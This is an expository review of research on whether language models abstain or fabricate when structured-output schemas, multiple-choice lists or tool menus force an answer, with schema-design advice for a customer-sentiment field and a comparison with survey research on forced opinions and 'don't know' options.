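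Usman interprets this as a choice, saying the models can produce the abstention value but "decline to spend it where it costs them an answer". The data don't establish that. Only two of the five models ever used the value, Qwen 2.5 7B nine times and Llama 3.1 8B three times. Those two may have inferred sentiment from the post's tone, which offers no such clue about controversy. The field's position could also matter, since controversy comes last in the output Usman describes. Reordering the fields would test this.

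The choice of models also limits the result. All five had fabricated in 82% to 100% of free-text trials, so there was little reason to expect them to abstain when filling in a schema. Usman did not test enforcement on any model that reliably abstains in free text. GPT-5.5 used the abstention option in every trial when the schema was given in the prompt, and it might do the same when a decoder enforces the schema.

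### Unanswerable questions with and without listed options

The stricter PhantomFill schema removes the abstention option. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps an abstention option in both of its conditions and removes the concrete answers in one. It uses 300 images of impossible or fictional things, with five questions about each. For example, one question about a horse with mechanical parts is what the horse consumes to keep its machinery running. In one condition the model saw four possible answers, none of them correct, and in the other it saw none. Both prompts included an instruction to return the number 5 if the model thought the answer was uncertain.

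GPT-4o abstained more often when the prompt didn't list answers to choose from. Its abstention rate rose from 57% to 89% for fictional and mythological figures, from 74% to 93% for mixtures of animals and objects, and from 48% to 69% for surreal scenes. For fictional and mythological figures, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 14% to 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 15% to 61%.

Part of this rise probably comes from the wording of the prompt. The version without listed answers still told the model to write "the option number", and 5 was the only number it mentioned. LLaVA 7B, a small open-weight model, seems to have followed that cue whether or not the question had an answer. It abstained on at least 95% of the unanswerable questions in that condition, but also on 97% of 1,000 ordinary questions that did have answers. Gemini's rate on the ordinary questions was only 15%, so the cue can't account for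 all of its abstentions. Some of the study's "unanswerable" questions are also not clearly unanswerable. "How does Zeus generate electricity?" has no scientific answer, but a reader of Greek myths could give a reasonable one.

Saadat and colleagues asked for a one-line justification with each answer. In some cases where a model failed to abstain, it had written that the premise was nonsensical. In preliminary tests, they had also seen models recognise in their reasoning that a question was unanswerable and then answer it anyway.

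### Questions whose correct answer is not on the list

Multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed separate a model's knowledge of the answer from its willingness to reject the list. Unlike the untranscribed ticket, these questions have a correct answer, and the model can often work it out.

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested models on simple additions with two wrong answers and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". A response counted as correct if the model pointed out that neither option was right or gave the right number itself. GPT-4o got every sum right when one of the options was correct, but when both were wrong, none of its responses counted as correct. Warning it that the answer might not be listed raised its score to only 0.9%. The same warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.1% to 99%.

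These models date from August 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The follow-up tests help to explain the behaviour, though. In one, removing the sentence "Respond solely with A or B" raised the share of correct responses from 9% to 84%, so the instruction, more than the two wrong options, caused most of the bad choices. In another, Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one every time, while Llama 3.1-405B always objected.

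Training to follow instructions may contribute to this. Without the warning, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B, which lacked that training, objected in 99% of trials, while the version trained on human preferences objected in 16%. In the DeepSeekMath family, the rate fell from 92% for the base version to 12% after training on instructions, but the version also trained on human preferences objected every time.

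When a model chooses a wrong option, it might pick the one that seems closest to the truth. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that models generally answer multiple-choice questions this way. They took questions that a model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, then asked it about each option separately. GPT-4o accepted as true 27% of the wrong options from a general-knowledge test. On Góral and colleagues' addition problems, models chose the number nearer to the correct sum only about 53% of the time, which fits this account less well. A model that has to answer at once may be choosing almost arbitrarily.

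Giving models an explicit way to abstain only partly helps. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with meaningless characters and told the models they could reply "no answer", GPT-4o did so on about 60% of questions and GPT-4o mini on about 33%.

Newer models do better, according to Kim and Jung's *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026). They removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions and let the model answer ABSTAIN. They told the model in the prompt that it would score 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and that it should abstain if no option was correct. They first discarded questions on which another option might also be right, such as one where 1:04 and 15:60 expressed the same ratio. On the remaining 1,118 questions, nine models chose a wrong option between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time.

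A wrong choice could still mean that the model didn't know the answer. To rule this out, Kim and Jung looked separately at the questions each model had answered correctly in all three runs when the correct option was present. The rates were only slightly lower, ranging from 8.6% for Qwen3-8B to 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano. The rate was 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Asked for the sum of an infinite series, GPT-5-mini correctly calculated about 1.58198, didn't find that value among the answer options, and chose 1.618 as the closest. In a graph-theory problem, it worked out that the answer was 3, noted that 3 was missing, and decided that the question must have been about a related problem whose answer is 6. Both responses would be sensible if the questions contained typing errors, but the prompt included an instruction to abstain when the correct answer was missing.

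The size of the penalty made almost no difference. Kim and Jung varied it from 0.5 to 2 points, and GPT-5-mini's rate on solved questions stayed at about 13%. This doesn't prove that models disregard penalties. If *p* is the model's probability that its best option is correct and *c* is the penalty, the expected score for choosing that option is

$$
4p - c(1-p)
$$

which is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(4 + *c*). The threshold is 11% for a penalty of 0.5, 20% for a penalty of 1 and 33% for a penalty of 2. A model that has concluded that every option is wrong should abstain at all three penalties, and one that is convinced the list must contain the intended answer should choose at all three. Only a model with an intermediate *p* would have reason to change its response.

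The wording of the instruction mattered much more. When the prompt only gave the scores and mentioned that abstaining was allowed, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it had solved. Telling it to abstain if unsure barely changed the rate (33%), perhaps because the model had high confidence in its calculation and the problem was in the list of options. Telling it to abstain if no option was correct reduced the rate to 9%.

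All of these results come from prompts that let the model write out its reasoning. When Kim and Jung asked for only the answer, GPT-4.1-mini's rate on questions it had solved rose from 28% to 58%, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from 95% to 48%. GPT-5-mini barely changed, probably because it reasons internally even when the prompt forbids an explanation. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which also reasoned internally, though at a low setting, went from 14% to 70%. For a model without internal reasoning, a one-field form is like the answer-only prompt, because the label is the first thing it writes about the ticket.

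## Abstention options in a schema and whether models use them

Vendors let a model decline to fill in a form, but they built this feature for unsafe requests. A developer who wants the model to be able to leave the untranscribed call unrated has to add an option for that to the schema.

### Refusal channels and null values

Safety refusals bypass the schema at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but a program can miss them. According to Anthropic's current guide, a refused response has the stop reason `refusal` but is still billed and still returns the success status code, 200. A program that checks only the status code will therefore try to read the refusal as a completed form.

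Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* attributes the `refusal` stop reason to classifiers that respond to potential policy violations. A ticket with no transcript violates no policy, so missing evidence alone does not trigger them.

The vendors' main suggestion for a field that may have no answer is `null`. On the ticket form this takes two changes, one to the type and one to the list:

```json
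"customer_sentiment": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "enum": ["positive", "negative", "mixed", null]
}
```

OpenAI's temperature example makes only the first change, so the field looks optional in the code but isn't under the JSON Schema standard. A developer can test whether OpenAI's decoder still accepts `null` by sending an input that doesn't mention a unit.

Anthropic's guide lists `null` among the values an enum may contain, but a request may include at most 16 fields that combine types, such as string or `null`, and at most 24 optional fields. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar that the software has to compile. For developers who reach these limits, the guide recommends making fields required where possible and suggests having Claude fill in a default where a reasonable one exists. A customer's mood has no reasonable default, unlike a temperature unit, so a developer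 who made that field required on the ticket form would remove the option to abstain in order to save compilation time.

Adding the string `unknown` to an enum avoids the problem because the field keeps a single type and stays required, so it counts towards neither limit.

### Tool calls with "None" on the list

A model may not use an abstention option even when the schema includes one. In Usman's tests, GPT-5.5 used it on every post, but five small models under constrained decoding never used it for the sentiment. Those five had rarely abstained in free text either, so the test couldn't show whether enforcing the schema made them less likely to abstain. Lee's tool-call study can show the effect of enforcement because it gave each model the same prompt under several decoding conditions.

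Lee took 200 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark in which a model must pick a software tool for a user. Each request appeared twice, once with ten tools that included the right one and once with ten that didn't. The prompt told the model to answer "None" if no tool fitted. Lee tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in English and again with the user's request translated into Korean. There were three conditions:

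- **Free.** The model could write up to 256 tokens.
- **One line.** The software stopped the model at the first line break.
- **One line from the list.** The decoder also blocked everything except the ten tool names and "None".

Constrained decoding limits which tokens can appear and ends the output as soon as the answer is complete. The middle condition is included to separate these two effects, because comparing only the first and third conditions would mix them.

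The table shows how often each model correctly answered "None" when no tool fitted.

| Model and language | Free | One line | One line from the list | Change from free to list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | −29.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | −8.8 |
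| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | +1.5 |

Accuracy changed by more than chance would explain in four of the six rows, and it fell in all four. The option to abstain was on the list throughout, so the decoder always allowed it, but the models chose it less often.

The second row shows why Lee separated the two effects. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping at the first line lowered the score by 20.0 points, because many responses ended before they contained a readable answer. Adding the list raised it by 19.5 points. The net change of −0.5 points alone would have hidden both effects.

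Across all the models, the list turned 698 failed one-line responses into correct abstentions. Of these, 545 had contained no readable answer, and none had been a correct decision that the scoring rule wrongly rejected. The other 153 were readable but wrong, so Lee's conclusion that a grammar repairs output and doesn't improve judgement is a little too simple. For the two smaller models, the accuracies in the table imply that the list repaired 615 abstentions but replaced 1,025 correct ones with the name of a tool. These counts include five runs of every item, so the number of distinct requests is smaller.

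On the other half of the test, where a suitable tool was available, enforcement raised the share of correct choices in all six rows, by between 10 and 63 points compared with free generation. The gains were largest for the 4-billion-parameter model, which in free text often named several tools at once, and Lee scored such responses as wrong. Over both halves together, accuracy rose by 7.7 points on average. Enforcement would benefit a company that loses as much from a missed tool call as from an unwanted one, but it could be a poor choice if the unwanted call transfers money.

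Lee found that blocked mass predicted the loss on an item above a threshold of about 0.48, but this threshold comes from an exploratory analysis and has an interval from 0.32 to 0.52. It would make a poor alarm, partly because a straight-line fit on blocked mass explained at most 16% of the variation between items in each model and language. Lee also sent the prompts as plain text for the model to continue. When the same prompts were sent in the chat format that deployed systems normally use, the models tended to restate the last line of the prompt before answering. As a result, the median blocked mass was at least 0.85 for every model and language, and an alarm set at 0.48 would have gone off for almost every item.

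Two of the predictions Lee made in advance were wrong. Correct abstentions did not fall more in Korean than in English, and blocked mass did not explain the differences between the languages. The absolute figures are probably too high, because every prompt without a suitable tool included two worked examples with the answer "None". This doesn't affect the comparison between conditions, because they used identical prompts.

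### Abstaining from actions in larger models

Models larger than Qwen3-4B also have trouble abstaining. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one version of each task the model should act, and in the other a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, makes acting wrong. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acts or always abstains scores 0. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining.

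Some models abstained too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem. The experiment shows that a capable model may go ahead even when it is free to decline, but it doesn't compare output schemas, so it can't show how much a schema would add to these failures.

Models can be more likely to fill in a form when they should abstain if the input happens to fit its fields. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, asked models whether a game was on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, but gave them only a tool for checking Nintendo Switch games. The tool had fields for title and region, and the request supplied both. Across five models of up to 14 billion parameters, the rate at which models started an unsuitable tool call on such items was as high as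 41.9%, compared with never above 0.16% when tools were paired with requests at random. The rate reached 90.4% when the tool had more fields and the request had a value for each.

To test whether the fit between the request and the fields caused the errors, the experimenters replaced one field with another that the request didn't fill. The error rate fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for Watt-Tool-8B. They had switched off the Qwen models' reasoning, so the figures describe quick decisions. An obviously irrelevant input is too easy a test for a form. A better test is a ticket that contains something plausible for every field but lacks the evidence that matters.

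### Too many abstentions on true/false questions

Models can also choose an abstention option on questions they could have answered correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 logic problems from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion is true or false. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite with those two options, then added "Unknown" as a third. Every problem in this part of the study had a definite answer.

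The addition reduced accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was affected most. On FLD its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%, and it chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of the problems.

Adding the same "Unknown" option barely changed the results on four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions. The largest drop was 4.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" more than 7.4% of the time. Difficulty can't explain the contrast with the true/false problems, since GPT-5.4-nano got only about half of one multiple-choice set right and still chose "Unknown" on just 5.6% of it. The lettering doesn't explain it either, because the drop on the true/false problems was about the same when Ling and colleagues labeled the answers A, B and C.

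The name of the option made little difference. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. In one response, the model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. A developer may therefore create an abstention option by accident. On the ticket form, a model with no other way to express uncertainty might use `mixed` this way, and the monthly chart would then show ambivalent customers where the company has no information. This example goes beyond the finding, because Ling and colleagues did not test a label with a meaning of its own.

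They call the effect abstention inflation and argue that it reflects a learned habit more than real uncertainty. Their main evidence is a second run, in which they took the problems on which a model had abstained and removed the third option. The models then got about 66% right. But guessing gets 50% right on a true/false question. If a model knew the answers to a share *k* of these problems and guessed the rest, then

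$$
k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.66
$$

which gives *k* = 0.32. On this simple model, about two thirds of the abstentions were on problems where the model had nothing better than a guess. That is an illustration, because a model can also be partly confident, but it makes the inflation look smaller than the 66% suggests.

The logic problems also give "Unknown" a second meaning. Both datasets include other problems whose premises don't settle the conclusion, and for those "Unknown" is the right answer. A model that fails to find a proof may therefore answer "Unknown" because it wrongly concludes that none exists, rather than to abstain. Another result fits this explanation. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because the problem was unanswerable or because they were unable to solve it. The models chose the first explanation between 94.6% and 100% of the time, though this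 was also a forced choice, since they could give no other explanation.

The "Unknown" option was still of some use, since the models chose it far more often when it was the right answer than when it wasn't. On the problems that did have answers, it reduced errors as well as correct answers. The averages below cover the three models and both datasets, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

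| Options offered | Correct | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, False | 79.3% | 20.7% | not available |
| True, False, Unknown | 59.5% | 6.0% | 34.5% |

The models answered fewer questions, but 91% of their answers were correct, up from 79%. Whether that improvement justifies the lost answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### When abstaining is worth it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes the cost explicit. The person setting the test picks a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

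$$
p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}
$$

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, because multiplying it by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below.

If *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. On the ticket with no transcript, a model that assigned equal probability to the three labels would have an expected score of about −1.67 points from choosing one.

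With no penalty, *t* is 0 and the expected score is *p*. Any chance of being right is then better than abstaining, and even the blind choice among three labels scores a third of a point on average. A benchmark that gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" rewards guessing, and so does a company that compares two versions of a form by counting correct entries.

In Ling and colleagues' results, which version is better depends on the scoring. On accuracy alone, the version without "Unknown" scores higher, 79.3 to 59.5. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, it scores 79.3 − 3 × 20.7 = 17.2 per 100 problems, while the version with "Unknown" scores 59.5 − 3 × 6.0 = 41.5. The two versions tie at a penalty of about 1.35 points, so the version with "Unknown" is better for anyone who needs to be more than about 57% certain before acting on an answer, despite the inflation. All of these problems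 are answerable, and the option would be more valuable if some were not.

A developer can aim for this rule, but a model may not follow it. To do so, the model needs probabilities that match how often it is right, and it has to act on the stated penalty. In Kim and Jung's experiment, changing the penalty hardly affected how often models chose a wrong option, but a plain instruction to abstain if no option was correct helped a great deal.

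### Choosing and placing the option

The simplest options, `null` and `unknown`, are equally easy for a program to read, but they have different weaknesses. `null` often has other meanings in a database, where it can indicate that a ticket is still waiting for processing or that the software crashed. Many reporting tools also leave `null` entries out of their totals, so the monthly chart would describe only the customers whose calls someone had transcribed, with no sign that the others were missing. `unknown` stays visible as its own bar on the chart, but it is vague, so a model has to work out from the field's name and description when it applies. OpenAI recommends giving fields clear names and descriptions, and testing to find the structure that works best.

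A form can also separate the reasons for having no answer. On the support tickets, `not_stated` could mean that a conversation took place but the ticket doesn't record it, and `not_applicable` that there was no conversation because a monitoring system opened the ticket. Staff could then ask for a recording in the first case and would have nothing to look for in the second. But each extra value adds a distinction that the model can get wrong. It seems safer to base these values on facts in the ticket than on the model's account of itself. A pair such as `not_in_ticket` and `could_not_work_out` would depend on the kind of self-diagnosis that was so one-sided in Ling and colleagues' study.

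A status field has the model record whether there is enough evidence before it gives an answer. The field's position matters because the model fills in the form in order, and each value influences the ones after it. If the status comes last, the model has already entered an answer such as `negative` before it considers whether the evidence is sufficient. OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema, but Anthropic's write all the required fields first, so an optional status field at the top of the schema will come after them in the output.

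Even in the right position, a separate status field can contradict the answer. A model could enter `insufficient_evidence` and then `negative`, because the schema still requires a sentiment. The schema can rule this out by offering two complete alternatives:

```json
"customer_sentiment": {
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["answered"]},
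        "value": {
          "type": "string",
          "enum": ["positive", "negative", "mixed"]
        }
      },
      "required": ["status", "value"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": {
          "type": "string",
          "enum": ["insufficient_evidence"]
        }
      },
      "required": ["status"],
      "additionalProperties": false
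    }
  ]
}
```

Once the model writes `insufficient_evidence`, the decoder allows it only to close the object. If it writes `answered`, it faces the original forced choice. Whether it abstains therefore depends on one early decision, which a model is better placed to make if it has reasoned about the ticket before starting the form. The structure also counts toward Anthropic's limit of 16 combined-type fields. OpenAI accepts such alternatives inside a field but not at the top level of a schema. Splitting the question in two might also have side effects, since "is there enough evidence?" is a yes/no question that a model may answer too cautiously or too readily.

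Developers may want to add a field for the reason. Anthropic cautions that asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning in a field can itself trigger a refusal, and advises asking for a short explanation instead.

A confidence field keeps more information than any of these, because different users can apply different thresholds to the same number. A billing team might act on anything above 0.6, while a legal team waits for 0.95. The number is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the entries marked 0.8 are right, and the company has to check this on tickets where it knows the answer. A confidence field works best alongside an abstention option, because the label stays in the database even when confidence is low. A chart built only from the `customer_sentiment` column will count a `negative` with a confidence of 0.1 as an unhappy customer.

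Human review is the most expensive choice, and it changes the threshold. Suppose a correct entry is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and a reviewer always finds the right answer at a cost of *h*. Sending the ticket to the reviewer is then worth 1 − *h*, and the model's own answer is better only when

$$
p > 1 - \frac{h}{1+c}
$$

With *c* = 3 and *h* = 0.4, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure, compared with 75% when the alternative is to leave the field empty. If reviewing costs as much as a correct entry is worth, the threshold returns to 75%. The formula assumes that the reviewer can find the correct answer, but a member of staff who opens the untranscribed ticket sees the same three facts as the model and has to phone the customer to learn more. If a model abstained as often as the models did on Ling and colleagues' logic problems, staff would have to review about a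 third of all tickets.

Models can abstain too little or too much, so a fair test of any of these designs needs matched pairs of inputs, such as the same ticket with and without its transcript. Testing only tickets with transcripts would make the form without `unknown` look better, and testing only tickets without them would favour a model that always abstains.

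## Survey experiments on forced opinions

Pollsters often ask people whether they support or oppose a policy without offering "don't know" as an answer. Someone who has never thought about the policy is in much the same position as a model that has to record a customer's mood for a call that has no transcript. Survey researchers have experimented with such questions for decades and still disagree about whether offering "don't know" improves a poll.

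### Answers that change between interviews

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions across successive interviews. On some questions, people changed sides so often that their answers looked almost random. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and had picked an answer because the interviewer asked for one. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

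Non-attitudes are hard to spot in the totals. Suppose a question has two options, a share *s* of respondents hold a firm opinion, and the rest choose at random each time. The share who give the same answer in two interviews is then

$$
s + \frac{1-s}{2}
$$

If 40% of people have a firm opinion and the rest guess at random between two answers, 70% give the same answer twice, so a researcher might think that most people have a stable view when most have none. Guessing also pulls the result towards an even split. If 80% of the people with opinions support the policy, measured support is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%.

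Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explain the same instability differently. In their model, people are ambivalent about most political issues and answer according to the considerations that come to mind at the time. In their view, most people do not have ready-made opinions as specific as a typical survey question. Someone asked about an inheritance tax might think of a family farm in one interview and of billionaires' children in the next. That person's answer would change, though neither answer was a blind guess.

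### Opinions about invented and obscure laws

A more direct way to find non-attitudes is to ask about something on which nobody can have an opinion. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. About a third of respondents favored or opposed repeal, according to the textbook page *Other problems with polls*. When the researchers offered "no opinion" as an answer, at most 10% took a position.

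Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1981) asked people about real bills on agricultural trade and monetary control that were so obscure that hardly anyone could have known them. About a third gave an opinion. The share fell to around one in ten when the interviewer used a filter, which means first asking whether the person had an opinion.

In interviews of this kind, interviewers usually don't read out "don't know" as an option, but they record it if a respondent volunteers it. This allowed most people to avoid giving an opinion on these laws. A form that accepted only "for" or "against" would have recorded an opinion on the Public Affairs Act from everyone who completed it.

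The people who did take a position may have been reasoning from the question's wording rather than guessing. A question about repealing an act implies that the act exists, and a respondent can try to work out from its name what it does. Someone who distrusts the government might want to repeal anything called a Public Affairs Act. Someone else might take "monetary control" to mean a measure against inflation and so favour the bill. These answers would reflect the respondents' general attitudes rather than opinions about the laws.

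Researchers can distinguish the two explanations because random guesses should split about evenly and be unrelated to a person's other answers, while inferences from the name should lean in one direction and match the person's other views. GPT-5.5 may have made a similar inference from the other details on the ticket when it entered "frustrated" for Usman's untranscribed calls. Such an answer can be informative on average even when it has no basis in the call.

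### The case against offering "no opinion"

Offering a "no opinion" option can also lose real opinions. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) analysed face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990 and found that the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) report in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* that many survey organisations follow their advice and leave the option out.

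Krosnick's explanation is satisficing, which means doing just enough to get by. To answer an opinion question properly, people have to understand it, recall what they know, weigh it and match the result to one of the options. "Don't know" lets them avoid this work. Without that option, they may do the work and report an opinion they really hold.

Whether a "don't know" option removes guesses or encourages satisficing, people should choose it more often on difficult questions and when they know less about politics. Counting who chooses it therefore can't settle which explanation is right. Researchers instead run split-ballot experiments, which randomly assign people to different versions of a question, and compare the quality of the answers. McClendon and Alwin (1993), in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, used this design in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio,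 to examine whether filters made answers more reliable.

The table uses the earlier example of 40 people with firm opinions and 60 who guess. In both the second and third rows, 30 of the 100 choose "no opinion", but different people do so in each row. The numbers are invented.

| Who chooses "no opinion" | Answers left | Same answer in two interviews | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the option is missing | 100 | 70% | 62% |
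| 30 of the 60 guessers | 70 | 79% | 67% |
| 12 people with opinions and 18 guessers | 70 | 70% | 62% |

If a no-opinion option mainly removes guesses, the remaining answers become more consistent. If it attracts people with and without opinions in equal proportion, the researcher loses 30 answers and the rest are no more consistent than before. Krosnick and colleagues' finding resembles this second case, shown in the last row. It is a reason not to offer the option, but it doesn't show that everyone who answers when the option is missing has an opinion, since 42 of the 70 people left in that row are still guessing.

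Adam Berinsky argues that some respondents also choose "no opinion" to hide a view they expect the interviewer to disapprove of, so polls can misjudge support for policies on sensitive subjects. In that case, an abstention option biases the results, because the people who use it hold different opinions from those who don't.

### An online experiment with eight policies

Elkjær and Wlezien tested a "don't know" option again in an online survey of 4,810 people in the United States, using questions on eight policies. A randomly chosen half of the respondents had that option, while the other half saw only two positions. The researchers told everyone before the survey began that they could skip any question.

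The group without a "don't know" option left a question blank only 10 times out of 19,240, while the group with the option answered "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times (15%). This is a problem for surveys that rely on skipping to identify people with no opinion. The General Social Survey, a large American survey, has a policy of leaving "don't know" out of attitude questions that people fill in themselves and letting them skip instead.

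The share who chose "don't know" depended heavily on the subject. It was 38.5% for the estate tax, a US tax on inheritances, and 20% for a cut in capital gains tax. For the other six questions, on subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage, it was between about 6% and 13%.

Average support for the policies was 67.3% without a "don't know" option and 58.8% with one, mainly because some people chose "don't know" instead. Among those who took a side, the balance shifted by only about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. This result favours Krosnick's advice for a pollster who wants to know only which side is ahead. On three of the eight questions, however, a position had majority support only when people could not say "don't know".

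The balance of opinion changed more among people who knew little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien asked five factual questions and separated out the 18% of respondents who got at most one right. On the estate tax, this group split almost evenly when forced to choose between keeping and eliminating it. With "don't know" available, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it. The views of the best-informed group hardly changed.

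Elkjær and Wlezien attribute such shifts to random guessing, but guessing alone probably can't explain one this large. Suppose that 39% of the people with an opinion wanted to keep the tax, that a share *d* had no opinion, and that half of these guessed "keep". To raise the total to 49%,

$$
39(1-d) + 50d = 49
$$

which gives *d* = 0.91. More than nine in ten of the low-information group would have to be guessing. If only half had no opinion, 59% of that half would have had to choose "keep". Perhaps people who know nothing about a tax tend to leave it in place, as Zaller and Feldman's model would allow. The estimate is also imprecise, and a smaller true shift would need fewer guessers.

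On infrastructure and abortion, leaving out "don't know" changed whether the least-informed or the best-informed group appeared more supportive. On three other questions, including the capital gains tax, the least-informed group did not shift in the direction that random guessing predicts. Omitting the option can therefore distort comparisons between groups on some subjects, but a researcher can't correct for this by assuming that every extra answer is a random guess.

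People who were offered a "don't know" option and still took a side were more confident than people who weren't offered one. The difference averaged 0.2 standard deviations and reached 0.6 on the estate tax, which suggests that the group without the option included more people with weak opinions or none. Still, 79% of the people who took a side on the estate tax said they were fairly or extremely sure, even though 38.5% chose "don't know" when they could. A follow-up question about confidence would probably not identify all of the forced answers.

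Later in the survey, Elkjær and Wlezien repeated three of the questions and switched the groups, so people who had been able to say "don't know" now couldn't. One respondent wrote to the researchers that their second answer about the estate tax was "forced and therefore invalid", because they had learned nothing about the tax since the first. The survey allowed this person to skip the question, but they answered it anyway.

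### Web surveys that block skipping

Most online survey software can require respondents to answer every question on a page before they move to the next. Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, call this forced answering and distinguish it from forced choice, which concerns the answers a question offers. Forced answering can apply even to a question that offers "prefer not to answer".

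Forced answering prevents missing data, but it may provoke reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that someone has taken away. Respondents can recover it by leaving the survey, and those who stay may give careless or false answers. In *Forced‐response in online surveys*, Stieger, Reips and Voracek (2007) found much higher dropout under forced answering in a study at the University of Vienna. According to Décieux and colleagues, 64.1% of the forced group left, compared with 18.6% of the group that could skip questions. The study was a quasi-experiment, in which the researchers did not fully control who was in which group, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the people in each group.

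Décieux and colleagues randomly divided 625 German university students into three groups for a survey on relationships and sexuality. One group could skip questions, one had to answer every question, and one could not skip but could choose "prefer not to answer" or a similar response. The software recorded every attempt to skip, and the researchers asked students at the end how many of their answers had been dishonest.

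| Result | Could skip | Could not skip | Could not skip, with "prefer not to answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the survey | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Tried to skip a question | 36.1% | 39.0% | 16.9% |
| Reported a dishonest answer | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| Failed an attention check | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.6% |

The dropout rates do not differ significantly, yet the paper concludes that forced answering increases dropout. The conclusion rests on the 80 people in the second group who tried to skip a question and received an error message, of whom 35% left. Décieux and colleagues compare them with a pool of everyone in the first group and the 125 people in the second who never tried to skip, of whom 9% left.

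That comparison is unfair, because people who try to skip are more likely to be reluctant already. The percentages imply that 28 of the 80 left but only one of the other 125, so moving those 125 into the comparison group lowered its dropout rate from 13.7% to 9%. A fair test would compare the 80 with the people in the first group who skipped a question when they could. The error message may well have made some people leave, but this experiment can't show how many.

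People reported dishonest answers least often when they could choose "prefer not to answer", and the differences among the three groups were statistically significant. People given that option still answered most questions, leaving an average of only 1.7 of about 100 items without a substantive answer. The honesty measure is weak because it relies on people to admit dishonesty and excludes anyone who left before the end.

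*The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior* (Sischka, Décieux and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which forced answering increased reactance and dropout and made answers to open questions shorter. A conference poster, *The influence of Forced Answering on response behavior in Online Surveys* (Sischka et al., 2017), gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. The 914 participants were again students at two German universities, but this time the researchers told each group at the start whether it could skip questions.

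People who were forced to answer were about 1.5 times as likely to leave the survey at any given point as people who could skip questions (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.11). Their answers to an open question averaged 54 characters, compared with 74 in the other group, and 3.6% were meaningless, compared with 0.8%. If people with nothing to say had left the question blank, the researchers could have seen that immediately, but random characters count as a completed answer until someone reads them.

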